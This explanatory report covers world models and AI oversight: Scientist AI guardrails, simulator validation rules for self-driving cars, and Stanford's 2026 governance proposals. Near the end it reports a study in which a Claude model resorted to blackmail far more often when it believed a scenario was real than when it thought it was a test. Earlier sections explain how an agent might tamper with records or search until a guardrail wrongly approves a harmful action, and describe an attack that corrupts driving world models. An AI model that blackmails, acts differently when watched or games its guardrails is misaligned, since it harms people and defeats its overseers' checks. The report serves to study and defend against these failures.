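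By late 2025 the plan had changed because general AI models had improved faster than expected, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). A dedicated team to develop AI for the gatekeeper looked much less valuable, since ordinary models would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme just before applications closed and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. One reason, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, was that events had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

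Nora Ammann, who took over as director, revised the plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity and runs until the end of 2027. Eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their subjects range from code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents.

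ARIA's programme stopped before it could test a gatekeeper at scale, so the agency's change of course doesn't show that gatekeepers fail. But its reasons for the change point to a difficulty for Scientist AI too. A guardrail protects people only from agents whose owners install it, and anyone who can download a capable model can run it without a guardrail.

One team continuing the earlier work interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how medicines move through them, and is now working with companies. Although a supply chain is easier to model than a patient, the team still needed those interviews to learn how it works.

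### Turning the predictor into an agent

The most obvious objection to Scientist AI is that a good predictor is most of what an agent needs. Someone could ask it which action *a* gives the best chance of reaching a goal,

*a* = arg max P(goal | *a*)

then carry out the answer, feed in the result and ask again. A few lines of code would be enough. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper and suggest that a criminal or an army might do it on purpose. They rely on guardrails, security and the law to prevent it.

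These replies depend on who holds the predictor. The training is meant to keep the predictor from developing goals, but it can't stop a person from giving it one. How much danger this adds depends on how good the predictor is. A stolen predictor no better than existing agents would change little, but people would have a strong reason to steal one good enough to supervise the most capable agents.

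### Deciding what counts as harm

A guardrail needs a definition of harm before it can estimate the chance of harm. For the clinic, "a missed treatment" is fairly clear, but an infusion two days late may be harmless for one patient and serious for another. Bengio proposes writing the rule in ordinary language and treating its possible meanings as further theories. If the predictor gives a 20% chance to the reading that counts a two-day delay as harm, that reading gets a 20% weight in the risk estimate. This avoids committing to one wrong reading, though somebody still has to provide examples from which the predictor can learn what people mean.

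Inaccurate records can also mislead the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that the theories "harm happened" and "somebody recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. If the calendar shows a treatment as completed when the patient went home without it, the evidence favours the second theory, which is wrong. An agent could cause this error by changing the calendar. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories under consideration, and could treat tampering with the records as a harm to block in advance.

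The 2026 design compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, using log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. In the clinic example, if the patient has a 0.5% chance of missing the treatment when the assistant does nothing and a 3.3% chance when it makes the move, the log-odds rise by about 1.9. This comparison avoids blaming the assistant for risks that were there anyway. But a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 7 in 100,000 gives nearly the same figure, so a clinic that used only this measure would treat a trivial risk like a serious one.

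### When the agent is stronger than the predictor

An agent may have information that the predictor lacks. In the household games described earlier, a stronger model made worse choices when given a weaker model's predictions. A guardrail has a harder task, because the agent may keep searching until it finds an action that the guardrail wrongly allows. Suppose the predictor misses one harmful action in a thousand. If its errors are independent and the agent tries a thousand harmful variants, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. This can happen without the agent intending harm, if it keeps revising its plan until the guardrail allows it.

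The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 safety argument leaves out hostile questions and hidden instructions aimed at the predictor. One reply is that more computing power brings the predictor closer to the correct probabilities, so it should become safer as it grows. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, an accurate enough world model must be possible. Even if so, the agent could have the accurate model while the guardrail has a worse one. The clinic could limit the number of attempts and have a person check whenever the guardrail refuses several similar moves in a row.

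### The time a check takes, and smaller world models

Weighing many theories before every action is slow, and exact Bayesian calculation is usually impossible. Bengio therefore proposes training a network to estimate the answer quickly and using the Explainer's longer reasoning for questions that require it. The clinic could reserve this slower check for infusions and other actions it can't undo.

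Simplifying the world model also saves time. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) studied the trade-offs of doing so. They consider a world model used to test an agent before release. The agent can't tell a small simulation from a complete one if both respond to its actions with the same observations at the same frequencies. Designers can therefore merge any states that make no difference to the agent.

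An inspector may need a distinction that the designers left out of the simulator. Suppose two patients miss an infusion, and one gets it at another hospital while the other falls ill at home. If their calendar entries look the same from then on, a simulator for an assistant that sees only the calendar can treat them as one case. The assistant behaves as it would in the full simulation, but an inspector can't use the simulator to find out how many patients were harmed.

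The smallest models may contain negative "probabilities". For example, three hidden states could have values of 0.5, 0.7 and −0.2, which add up to 1. If the agent can't tell the last two apart, it sees two results with a chance of 0.5 each, like a fair coin. But because the third value is negative, it makes no sense to ask how often that state occurred. Rosas and colleagues prove that allowing such values always makes it possible to reach the smallest number of states. The drawback is that nobody can follow what happens inside the model from one step to the next.

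An inspector may also want to run the model backwards, from a missed infusion to the decision that led to it. Rosas and colleagues show that this works only if one can infer the earlier state from the later one and the action between them, without knowing the agent's other actions. Many models don't meet this condition. An organisation might therefore keep a fast model for routine checks and a larger, readable one for investigations, but an auditor would have to check that the two agree.

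### LawZero and who would audit the predictor

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to build Scientist AI. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership for computing power in Canada.

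Scientist AI's main result so far is the safety argument that LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents as a formal safety case. The paper sets requirements for turning raw sources into labelled records but gives no finished method. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to train its predictor from scratch. Of the three papers by Bengio's teams, only the one from 2024 includes an experiment, the game with the levers. Nobody has yet shown that a predictor of this kind can judge a capable agent's plans on real work.

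In this plan, LawZero would hold the predictor at first. As a non-profit it has no shareholders, so it has less reason than a company to loosen a limit that reduces sales. It still depends on funders who expect results, and ten of the sixteen people who wrote the safety argument work there. Anyone can criticize their argument, but it isn't an audit. The conflict of interest would be worse if the company that sells the clinic its assistant also ran the guardrail, because every blocked action makes the company's product look less useful. The clinic or an independent body would be a better choice to set the limit. The risk of misuse is a reason not to publish the predictor's weights, so auditors would probably have to work on the holder's premises.

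*AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI inside a larger system of independent verification and operational controls. Consequence-invariance is a property of how developers trained the predictor, so verifiers would need to see the training records, including how the team chose between versions, as well as the predictor's answers. An auditor should also test the labels that separate facts from claims, since one wrong label could lead the predictor to treat an old phone list as established fact. Ammann similarly argues that as AI takes over checking proofs, safety comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine closely.

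The guardrail also removes some of the evidence an auditor needs. When it blocks a move, nobody finds out whether the patient would have missed the treatment, so the records show the harm it failed to prevent but not how often it was too cautious. The random group that could help the job centre is hardly an option here, because the clinic would have to let some blocked infusion moves go ahead. An auditor would have to use cases where staff overruled the guardrail, or run the blocked moves in a simulator and check how far the simulator can be trusted.

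## Self-driving cars and the regulators who must assess their simulators

Vehicle regulators already have to decide how far to trust simulators, because companies test self-driving cars in simulated traffic and offer some of the results as evidence of safety. A simulator is a world model, learned or hand-built, that stands in for reality while people train or test another system. Regulators have to judge its validity for use, meaning whether it matches reality closely enough for the decision that depends on it. A simulator that draws trees badly may be good enough for testing brakes but not for testing cameras.

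### Waymo's learned simulator

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, and billions more in simulation. That month Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a network that generates what a car's sensors would record. Waymo built it from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and ordinary videos don't contain lidar data.

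Most driving simulators learn only from the recordings of one company's cars, so they have little information about events those cars never encountered. Training on general videos helps fill this gap. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded street with furniture floating in it. Engineers can request such a scene in words, or place other road users and set the traffic lights themselves. They can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

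They can also change how the car drives. If a real car gave way to another driver, the simulator can show what might have happened had it gone first. The simulator is a world model in the sense used here because its prediction depends on the car's action. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings produce degraded images when the new route differs too much from the original.

Such a simulator is most useful where its output is hardest to check. Waymo can compare simulated rain with its many recordings of rain, but it is unlikely to have lidar recordings of elephants. If the real car gave way, a simulation in which it doesn't is even harder to check, because nobody knows how the other driver would have reacted. Waymo describes the results as realistic and consistent but published no error figures with the announcement.

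### What the EU requires of a simulator

Before a car maker can sell a model in the European Union, a national authority must examine the model and issue a certificate, a process called type-approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for fully automated vehicles that drive in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. The part on the credibility of simulation tools covers what a tool can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the car and the conditions in question.

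The maker has to set out the evidence in a "simulation handbook". The right-hand column of this table applies the main requirements to a hypothetical simulator that has to predict how a car brakes on a wet road.

| What the maker must document | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumptions and known limits | The simulator treats all wet roads as equally slippery |
| Origin and quality of the data | Which braking tests the grip figures came from, and on which surfaces |
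| Sensitivity | How much the stopping distance grows if the road has slightly less grip |
| Match with physical tests | Simulated and measured speed at each moment of braking |
| Uncertainty | The range of likely stopping distances, and the safety margin this calls for |
| Versions | Which release of the simulator produced each result |

The regulation suggests comparing simulations with physical tests on measures such as how often the sensors detect an object, how position and speed change over time, and when the car starts to brake. It sets no general standard for how close the match must be. The maker chooses the tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. A maker could therefore choose a lenient tolerance, and only an authority with enough expertise would notice.

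The authority must assess the handbook and may also carry out physical tests of the complete simulation tool. Read literally, one sentence about the competence of the maker's simulation staff forbids the authority to replace its own judgment with the maker's, but the drafters may have meant the reverse.

The rules for the car itself are stricter. Approval may not rest on simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests on a track and on the road. These include, where relevant to the car's intended use, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and a vehicle in front that brakes hard to a standstill. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and other conditions, so the maker can't prepare the car for one known set. The track must also match the conditions, such as grip, in which the car will drive. For untested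 conditions, the maker must satisfy the authority in some other way that the car is safe.

After approval, the maker must report serious accidents without delay and show in a yearly report that the car performs on the road as it did in the assessment before sale. This comparison is also a late check on the simulator, since a large difference would suggest that some of the earlier evidence was wrong.

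The requirements fit older simulators better than learned ones. The 2022 text assumes that a simulator has parts, such as a model of the steering or of a camera, with parameters that engineers can adjust one at a time to see what changes. A network that generates camera and lidar data directly may have no separate number for the reflectivity of a wet road. The regulation still allows the maker to compare the network's output with real recordings, but explaining why the two differ would be much harder.

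So far the EU has limited the consequences of a mistake by capping the number of cars. Under the special scheme for small series, makers can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. It leaves the credibility requirements unchanged.

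### The United Nations rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two sets of rules for automated driving with the same technical content but different legal routes. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle software company AUTOCRYPT, UN Regulation No. 185 works through type-approval, and countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. Countries write the other, a Global Technical Regulation, into their own law, whether they use type-approval or let manufacturers certify their own cars.

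Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the Global Technical Regulation was fully in effect by early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Adoption would therefore come at the end of January 2027, which fits the date a UN official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The Global Technical Regulation has no effect on manufacturers in a country until that country adopts it.

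The rules require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human. Makers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend less on tests with fixed pass marks than on how the maker manages safety, monitoring after sale and the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists independent internal and external audits among the requirements.

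*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London, describes the draft's requirements for simulators. Makers must document each tool's scope, limits, assumptions and sources of error, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. Like the EU rules, the draft sets no fixed level of accuracy but requires better evidence for riskier uses. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and gains from such a rule. He plausibly explains that there is no threshold because tools are hard to compare, as each one's accuracy depends heavily on how engineers set it up. An industry group is working on common measures.

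Mutual recognition makes each authority's skill more important, because a car approved by a lenient authority can enter other countries too. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones across UN vehicle rules had not yet settled what qualifications authorities and testing bodies need, or how large the safety margins should be.

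### The United States

American car makers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the cars before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and some, such as California, require permits.

The United States supported the UN vote, but that doesn't oblige it to adopt the rules in full. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was technically sound and how it might affect innovation. It explained that a country can adopt all or part of such a regulation, or notify the forum that it can't. If the United States adopted the simulator requirements but kept self-certification, the maker would be the first to judge its own simulator, and a federal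 inspector might see the evidence only after a crash.

The American approach produces more evidence from real roads. Waymo drove its nearly 200 million miles without first having to satisfy a federal authority about its simulators, while the EU's small-series limit would have slowed it. Passengers and other road users bore the risk while the evidence accumulated. Outsiders can use that evidence only if they can see it. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and in March NHTSA (2026) applied to continue this for three years with lighter requirements that focus on the most safety-critical information.

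### How a dangerous car can pass a simulated test

Suppose a company trains a car in a simulator that understates skidding. On wet roads, the simulator's tyres can slow the car with a force of 0.6 times its weight, but real tyres on the same roads manage only 0.4. The distance a car needs to stop, leaving out reaction time, is

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *v* is the speed, *μ* the grip (0.6 or 0.4) and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The car can see 40 metres ahead, and its training rewards short journeys as long as it never hits anything. It learns to drive at the highest speed from which it can stop within 40 metres. With a grip of 0.6, that is about 78 km/h.

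The company then tests the car in the same simulator. A broken-down van appears 40 metres ahead, and the car stops just in time in each of a million test runs. On a real wet road, it would need 60 metres to stop and would hit the van at about 45 km/h. A safe speed would have been 64 km/h.

If a simulator overstates how well tyres grip the road, a company that trains and tests its car in that simulator won't discover the mistake. More test runs will only make the company more confident in the car. Training also makes the mistake more harmful than a random error, because the car is rewarded for quick journeys and so learns to use all the extra grip.

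A single braking test on a wet track would expose the fault, since the car would stop 20 metres later than predicted. A test on a dry track might miss it, because the simulator could be right about dry roads. An inspector has to compare the simulator with real driving in the conditions where the car will rely on it. The EU's rule that the track's grip must match the car's intended conditions helps, but someone still has to choose the wet surface. If the car may also drive on ice, the company needs a separate comparison for ice.

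A second simulator helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistake. If both take their grip figures from the same faulty measurements, both could pass an unsafe car. The UN rules could allow a circular test at the last stage, when an assessor runs tests to confirm the maker's results. A European Commission proposal for guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let the assessor run these tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the simulation tool. If the assessor used the maker's own tool, the result would depend on how well someone had already checked that tool against real driving. The guidance still had to go through further drafting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

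### Why it takes 300 million miles to rule out a rare event

Real driving can reveal hazards that nobody thought to simulate, but it does so slowly. If fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without one is

e^(−*rN*)

This falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. So after *N* miles with no fatal crash, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

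3/*N*

To show that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, roughly the death rate on American roads, a company needs to drive 300 million miles without a death. With one fatal crash, it needs about 474 million. Even if Waymo's first 200 million miles had included no deaths, they would have shown only that the rate was below 1.5 per 100 million.

A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would take five years to cover 300 million miles. During that time the company would update the software many times, and strictly speaking the early miles are evidence about the early software. No company can drive that far before approval, so regulators have good reason to accept simulation as part of the evidence.

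Simulated miles can't simply be added to real ones, because a billion simulated miles without a death show only that deaths are rare in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a hazard that kills one person every 50 million real miles, the real rate is at least two deaths per 100 million miles, however long the simulation runs.

Less serious events provide a faster check. An event that happens once in a million miles, perhaps a certain kind of minor collision, should happen several times in five million. The company can compare how often it happens in the simulator and on the road, and look for the cause if the rates differ. A good match makes the simulator more believable, but it doesn't prove that the simulator is right about fatal crashes, which may have different causes, such as high speed on a wet road at night.

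### What a safety case needs from a world model

Jie Zou of the University of York argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) that a safety case needs more than good predictions. Engineers also need to know when the predictions stop being reliable and what that means for safety. Zou therefore argues that a world model used to support a safety claim should represent its assumptions, its uncertainty, the causes of events, acceptable behaviour and the limits within which the car may operate. Most current models leave much of this out.

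Causes matter because a safety case has to cover changes that the data may not contain. Suppose human drivers slow down so much in fog that serious crashes are no more common than in clear weather. A model trained on their records could correctly predict few crashes in fog. But the prediction would be wrong for a car that kept its normal speed, because the drivers' caution had prevented crashes. In Zou's similar example, a model learns that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions, but engineers need to know what happens when visibility gets worse during a drive.

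Zou also warns that a company's models can be inconsistent with each other. For example, a maker might have tested its car only in simulated fog with at least 100 metres of visibility, while a monitor in the car stops it only when visibility falls below 50 metres. The car would then drive in visibility of 50 to 100 metres, which nobody had tested, even though both the simulator and the monitor worked as intended. An inspector who examined each separately could easily miss this. In the post, Zou promises a type of causal world model to deal with such problems but doesn't yet present or test one.

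Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, focus on the model inside the car. A self-driving car uses its sensors to build a picture of the road and everyone on it, predicts what will happen next and chooses its actions accordingly. A company can add a guard, much like the guardrails that Worden and Bengio propose, but the guard checks each planned action against the same picture. If the picture shows an empty lane where a cyclist is riding, the guard will approve a move into that lane. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the model's accuracy is the main thing to assure, and that nobody can guarantee it when a trained network has built the model.

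Bloomfield and Rushby suggest two ways round this. The first is a guard with its own, much simpler model. Automatic emergency braking needs little more than a radar and the equations for how a car slows down, so engineers can give strong assurance for a narrow task such as avoiding a collision with whatever is ahead on a motorway. But the guard may brake hard for no good reason and cause a crash from behind. To avoid this, the second approach adds a layer between the main system and the guard. In their example, the main system identifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A second system, which can't identify the object, changes lanes early to be safe, so the emergency brake isn't needed. This works best if the two systems make different mistakes, and they admit it is difficult to show how much protection the difference provides.

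The other way is to have the car constantly predict its next sensor readings and compare them with the actual ones. A large error indicates that its model is wrong. In the wet-road example, the car would detect at the first gentle braking that it was slowing less than expected, and could reduce its speed before it met the van. This check wouldn't depend on the simulator's grip figure being right, but the car would have to brake before it could detect the low grip, and it might reach the first icy bend before then.

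Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on language models. They say in their conclusion that language models have no world model at all, but the Othello networks described earlier are evidence against that. Elsewhere in the paper, Bloomfield and Rushby allow that implicit models may emerge. Their practical advice would still apply in that case. They recommend checking a language model's output against an external model that people can inspect, because an implicit model of unknown quality is a poor basis for a safety case.

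### Applying the rules to software agents

The clinic's assistant could fail in the same way as the car. Suppose its developers train it in a simulated booking system where every text message reaches the patient. It learns to move infusions and notify people by text, and it passes every test in the same simulator. At the clinic, some phone numbers are out of date, so some patients don't get the message. Comparing the simulator with the clinic's delivery records would serve the same purpose as testing the car on a wet track, and would take an afternoon. Most of the EU's handbook would also apply. A vendor could be required to state which version of a simulator produced each result, what the simulator assumes about patients and where its predictions have differed from real outcomes.

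Software agents are easier to test in some ways. Developers can often use an exact copy of the real booking system, which they can't do with a city. The clinic's risks are also much more common than fatal crashes, so measuring them takes far less evidence. By the same 3/*N* rule, 300 moves without a missed treatment would show that the risk is below 1%, and 3,000 would show that it is below 0.1%.

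That calculation assumes the moves are independent, but the clinic's moves all use the same phone list. If all 300 took place in the week after someone updated the list, they would provide little evidence about the risk six months later. A clinic would get better evidence from moves spread over a year and across different groups of patients.

Patients are harder to model than tyres, partly because they may behave differently once they know a machine can move their appointments. A copy of the booking system contains no patients, so it can show that a message went out but not whether anyone acted on it. Car crashes are hard to overlook, and manufacturers have to report serious ones. A missed infusion may appear in the records as a cancelled appointment, so a reporting rule for agents would first have to require someone to find out what happened to the patient.

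A self-driving car's approval covers a defined set of roads, speeds and weather. A general software agent has no such limits unless its owner sets them. If the vendor adds a tool or replaces the underlying language model, earlier tests may no longer apply. A regulator could approve an agent with a particular model and set of tools to reschedule routine appointments, and require new tests before it handles infusions.

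In most places, nobody has to approve a booking assistant before a clinic uses it, so the clinic has to check it or trust the vendor. Proposals that Stanford researchers published in 2026 address, among other concerns, public buyers that depend on a vendor's simulator. European car makers have to supply a handbook because the authority can refuse them a certificate. A clinic could get something similar by refusing to sign the contract until the vendor provides its test results and lets an outside inspector compare the simulator with the clinic's own records.

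## Stanford's 2026 proposals on who should hold and test world models

In July 2026, researchers at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) proposed public test methods and purchasing rules for world models. These would help buyers such as clinics, which can refuse to sign a contract until they see a vendor's test results, though few would know which results to ask for. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) argue that AI policy has so far dealt with what systems say and what they may do, and that it should also cover whether a learned environment is valid for its use.

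The clinic's assistant might harm a patient even if it breaks no rule about content, such as a ban on dangerous medical advice, and never exceeds its authority, such as by editing a calendar without permission. This could happen because its developers trained it in a simulated clinic where every text message arrives. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fault in a simulator affects every system trained in it and every certificate that relies on it.

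Stanford's 2026 proposals sort world models into renderers, which show what a place looks like; simulators, which work out how it behaves; and planners, which choose actions. A renderer can produce a convincing picture of a new hospital wing without capturing how patients and staff would move through it. But the proposals advise against separate thresholds for each category, because companies could game them and single networks increasingly do all three jobs. They would base the rules on how people use a system, and make them stricter the closer it comes to safety-critical decisions or physical action.

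### Why existing benchmarks are not enough

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. VBench, an early benchmark for video generators, measures how good a video looks and how well it matches the request, but not whether the objects in it obey physical laws. VideoPhy and PhyGenBench test physical common sense, and WorldArena also measures how useful a model is for training and testing robots. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-wrote the brief, adds that leading models now score almost perfectly on simulated tasks but remain unreliable in the real world. Those tasks therefore no longer distinguish well between systems.

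*National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), published the same month by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, gives figures for this gap. It cites Physics-IQ, a benchmark that found almost no correlation between how realistic a generated video looked and how well it followed the laws of physics. Mistakes may become harder to see as the pictures improve. The report also cites a study of world models for driving and robotics, in which cars changed direction for no reason and objects passed through barriers. No model in that study averaged more than 3 out of 4 on the safety criteria.

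A better benchmark would help, but a single score isn't enough to determine whether a model is valid for a particular use. That is a good reason to divide the work as the Stanford researchers propose, with a national standards agency developing the methods and each sector's agency deciding what conditions a system must handle.

### Data that pair actions with results

A world model needs records of actions and what followed them, such as a robot's movements or the steering commands and sensor readings from a fleet of cars. Zhang and colleagues call these records the scarcest input. Ordinary video is plentiful, but learning what happens when a machine turns a valve requires running a physical machine. Companies with many machines in use collect more records every day, which helps them build better models and sell more machines. Li told Stanford HAI that start-ups, universities and public institutions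 can't catch up.

That may be too pessimistic about getting started. V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings, all from a public collection. Tran notes that Google DeepMind's Genie 3 infers from unlabelled video what action took place between frames. Neither method helps much with events missing from public recordings, though, such as a surgical robot's behaviour when one of its motors begins to fail. The companies that operate the machines have a much stronger advantage with such events.

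Tran expects this advantage to be spread across industries. Computing power can't replace the sensor readings from a jet engine or a chemical plant, so different firms may lead in different fields. No single AI company would then control every field, but an airline might still have only one supplier with a good model of its engines.

The clinic is in a better position than the airline. The clinic's vendor may have records of millions of moved bookings, but only the clinic can find out whether the patient received the infusion. If clinics pooled these results, with proper protection for patients, they would own the data the vendor most needs to improve its predictions.

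### Buyers who depend on the vendor's simulator

A city that buys a self-driving shuttle needs to know how it handles rare and dangerous situations, and simulation is often the only practical way to test many of them. The most useful simulator is usually the vendor's own, because it includes details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. Zhang and colleagues warn that a city without access to it, or to an independently checked alternative, depends on the vendor both to build the shuttle and to confirm that it is safe. If the vendor also trained the shuttle in that simulator, the test could be circular in the same way as the wet-roads test described earlier.

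Russell Wald, HAI's executive director and the brief's other lead author, told Stanford HAI that governments could come to depend on a few companies for critical functions if they can't inspect or replace these simulators. Staff can also lose the skills to work without the simulators. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a crane operator whose knowledge of how to carry out a lift passes into a company's simulation. The clinic's receptionist may know which patients never read their texts. If the clinic stops employing a receptionist, it may have no one who would notice that the assistant's predictions are wrong.

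### Shared data, test methods and outside evaluators

The Stanford researchers think a rigid rulebook would be premature, and most of their remedies rely on public money and purchasing. They want the National Science Foundation to coordinate shared robot datasets, and simulators for public purposes such as disaster response. It would do this through the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop shared test methods, and existing safety regimes would continue to require field tests until those methods are ready.

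Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the science for rigorous audits does not yet exist, so they want governments to fund it as research. Amy Zegart, a political scientist and co-author, goes further on purchasing. She told Stanford HAI that the federal government should require independent testing, access to the simulator and real-world validation for every such system it buys.

They also say that outsiders should choose the test conditions as well as carry out the tests. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a shuttle needs an emergency stop on 2% of trips in heavy rain and on 0.01% of dry trips. If the vendor picks a set of tests in which 1% of trips are rainy, the overall rate is

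0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.03%

In a city where it rains heavily on 20% of trips, the rate is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.01% ≈ 0.41%

An independent laboratory could run the vendor's tests correctly and still report a rate 14 times too low for that city. Similarly, the clinic's vendor could choose test patients who all confirmed their phone numbers in the past month.

Simulators of streets and hospitals also need recordings of the people in them. Privacy rules normally require companies to collect only the data they need, but developers often don't know what a simulator needs until they have built it. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest applying the rule in stages. Once developers have validated a simulator, they would keep raw sensor data only for further validation and delete the rest. The researchers also want privacy law to cover what a model infers, such as a household's daily routine,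 because deleting a recording doesn't delete a profile a company has already derived from it.

### Records for reconstructing an incident

Zhang and colleagues want systems to keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, what state they inferred and what they did. Investigators could then reconstruct an accident and work out who had failed in their duty. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* would add to this record the software versions, the action the system first proposed, the decision of any safety layer and any human intervention. It also recommends recording near misses, because they reveal dangers before anyone is injured.

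If a patient of the clinic missed an infusion, such a record could point to quite different faults:

| What the record shows | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|
| The calendar gave the wrong treatment deadline | The clinic's data |
| The calendar was right, but the assistant predicted almost no risk | The assistant's world model |
| The assistant predicted a high risk and moved the infusion anyway | Its policy, or the limit somebody set |
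| The assistant asked for approval and a person gave it | What the person knew, and how much time they had |

The inferred state is the hardest part to record. An assistant with only an implicit world model has no separate prediction to save. Developers could have it write one down before each action, but the experiments with household games showed that a written prediction can work mainly as a reminder. It may therefore not reveal why the assistant chose the action. Developers could save V-JEPA 2's explicit predictions, but nobody can read them directly. Zhang and colleagues accept that people can only partly interpret these models, and conclude that human oversight is essential when the stakes are highest.

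Keeping detailed records also conflicts with deleting personal data. A company could overwrite the records after a fixed time unless someone reports an incident, as cockpit voice recorders do. But it may take weeks for anyone to discover a missed infusion, and people can't report near misses they don't notice. The clinic would have to keep its records for at least as long as it normally takes to find out what happened to the patient.

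### The interests behind the Stanford brief

Zhang and colleagues disclose that Li is on partial leave from Stanford and is co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, which sells world models. They also disclose that HAI has received money from several companies named in the brief, including Nvidia and Google. They say no outside body sets HAI's research agenda and that they had full authority over the findings.

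Some of their proposals, such as independent tests and access to simulators, would cost these companies money, as they would any vendor. Others could help World Labs. It has no robotaxi fleet like Waymo's, so publicly funded data on actions and results would be useful to it. The division into renderers, simulators and planners comes from a post by Li on World Labs' blog. The brief uses the company's product Marble as an example of a renderer, and renderers used for design would face the lightest checks. Lighter checks are reasonable if the rules depend on how a model is used, but someone without a stake in the answer should decide when the use has changed, for example when architects start to rely on a generated hospital wing to plan fire exits.

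### Attacks, opaque predictions and legal duties

Tran shares the Stanford researchers' concern about training environments but focuses more on deliberate attacks. In February 2026, researchers published an attack on world models that generate driving scenes. They altered the spatial data the models received, which let them add or remove vehicles or shift lanes while the videos still looked normal. Evaluators judged up to 55% of the targeted attacks successful. Training a driving system on the corrupted videos made its object detection about 4% worse and its planning about 20% worse. An inspector who only watched the videos would probably have missed the problem, so a check has to cover who could alter the training data as well as how realistic the output looks.

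Tran also calls JEPA-type models inherently opaque. But Tran reports that Nabla, a clinical AI company that works with LeCun's AMI Labs, expects the models' explicit internal state to provide a clear audit trail that could help regulators approve more autonomous tools. Software can store each predicted state, but the record would be useful to a regulator only if someone could also translate those states into statements about the patient and check the translation.

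Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Tran cites an Anthropic study in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real, but in 6.5% when it thought the scenario was a test. Newer models may behave better, but an agent with a better world model could more easily notice that a simulated clinic is fake. Inspectors would therefore need more realistic simulators as agents improve.

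Tran concludes that regulators may have to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability after release, and on monitors that can intervene while a system is running. The Stanford researchers put more weight on tests before release. A recall comes too late for the first victims of irreversible harm, so tests and monitors that can stop an action matter more in those cases.

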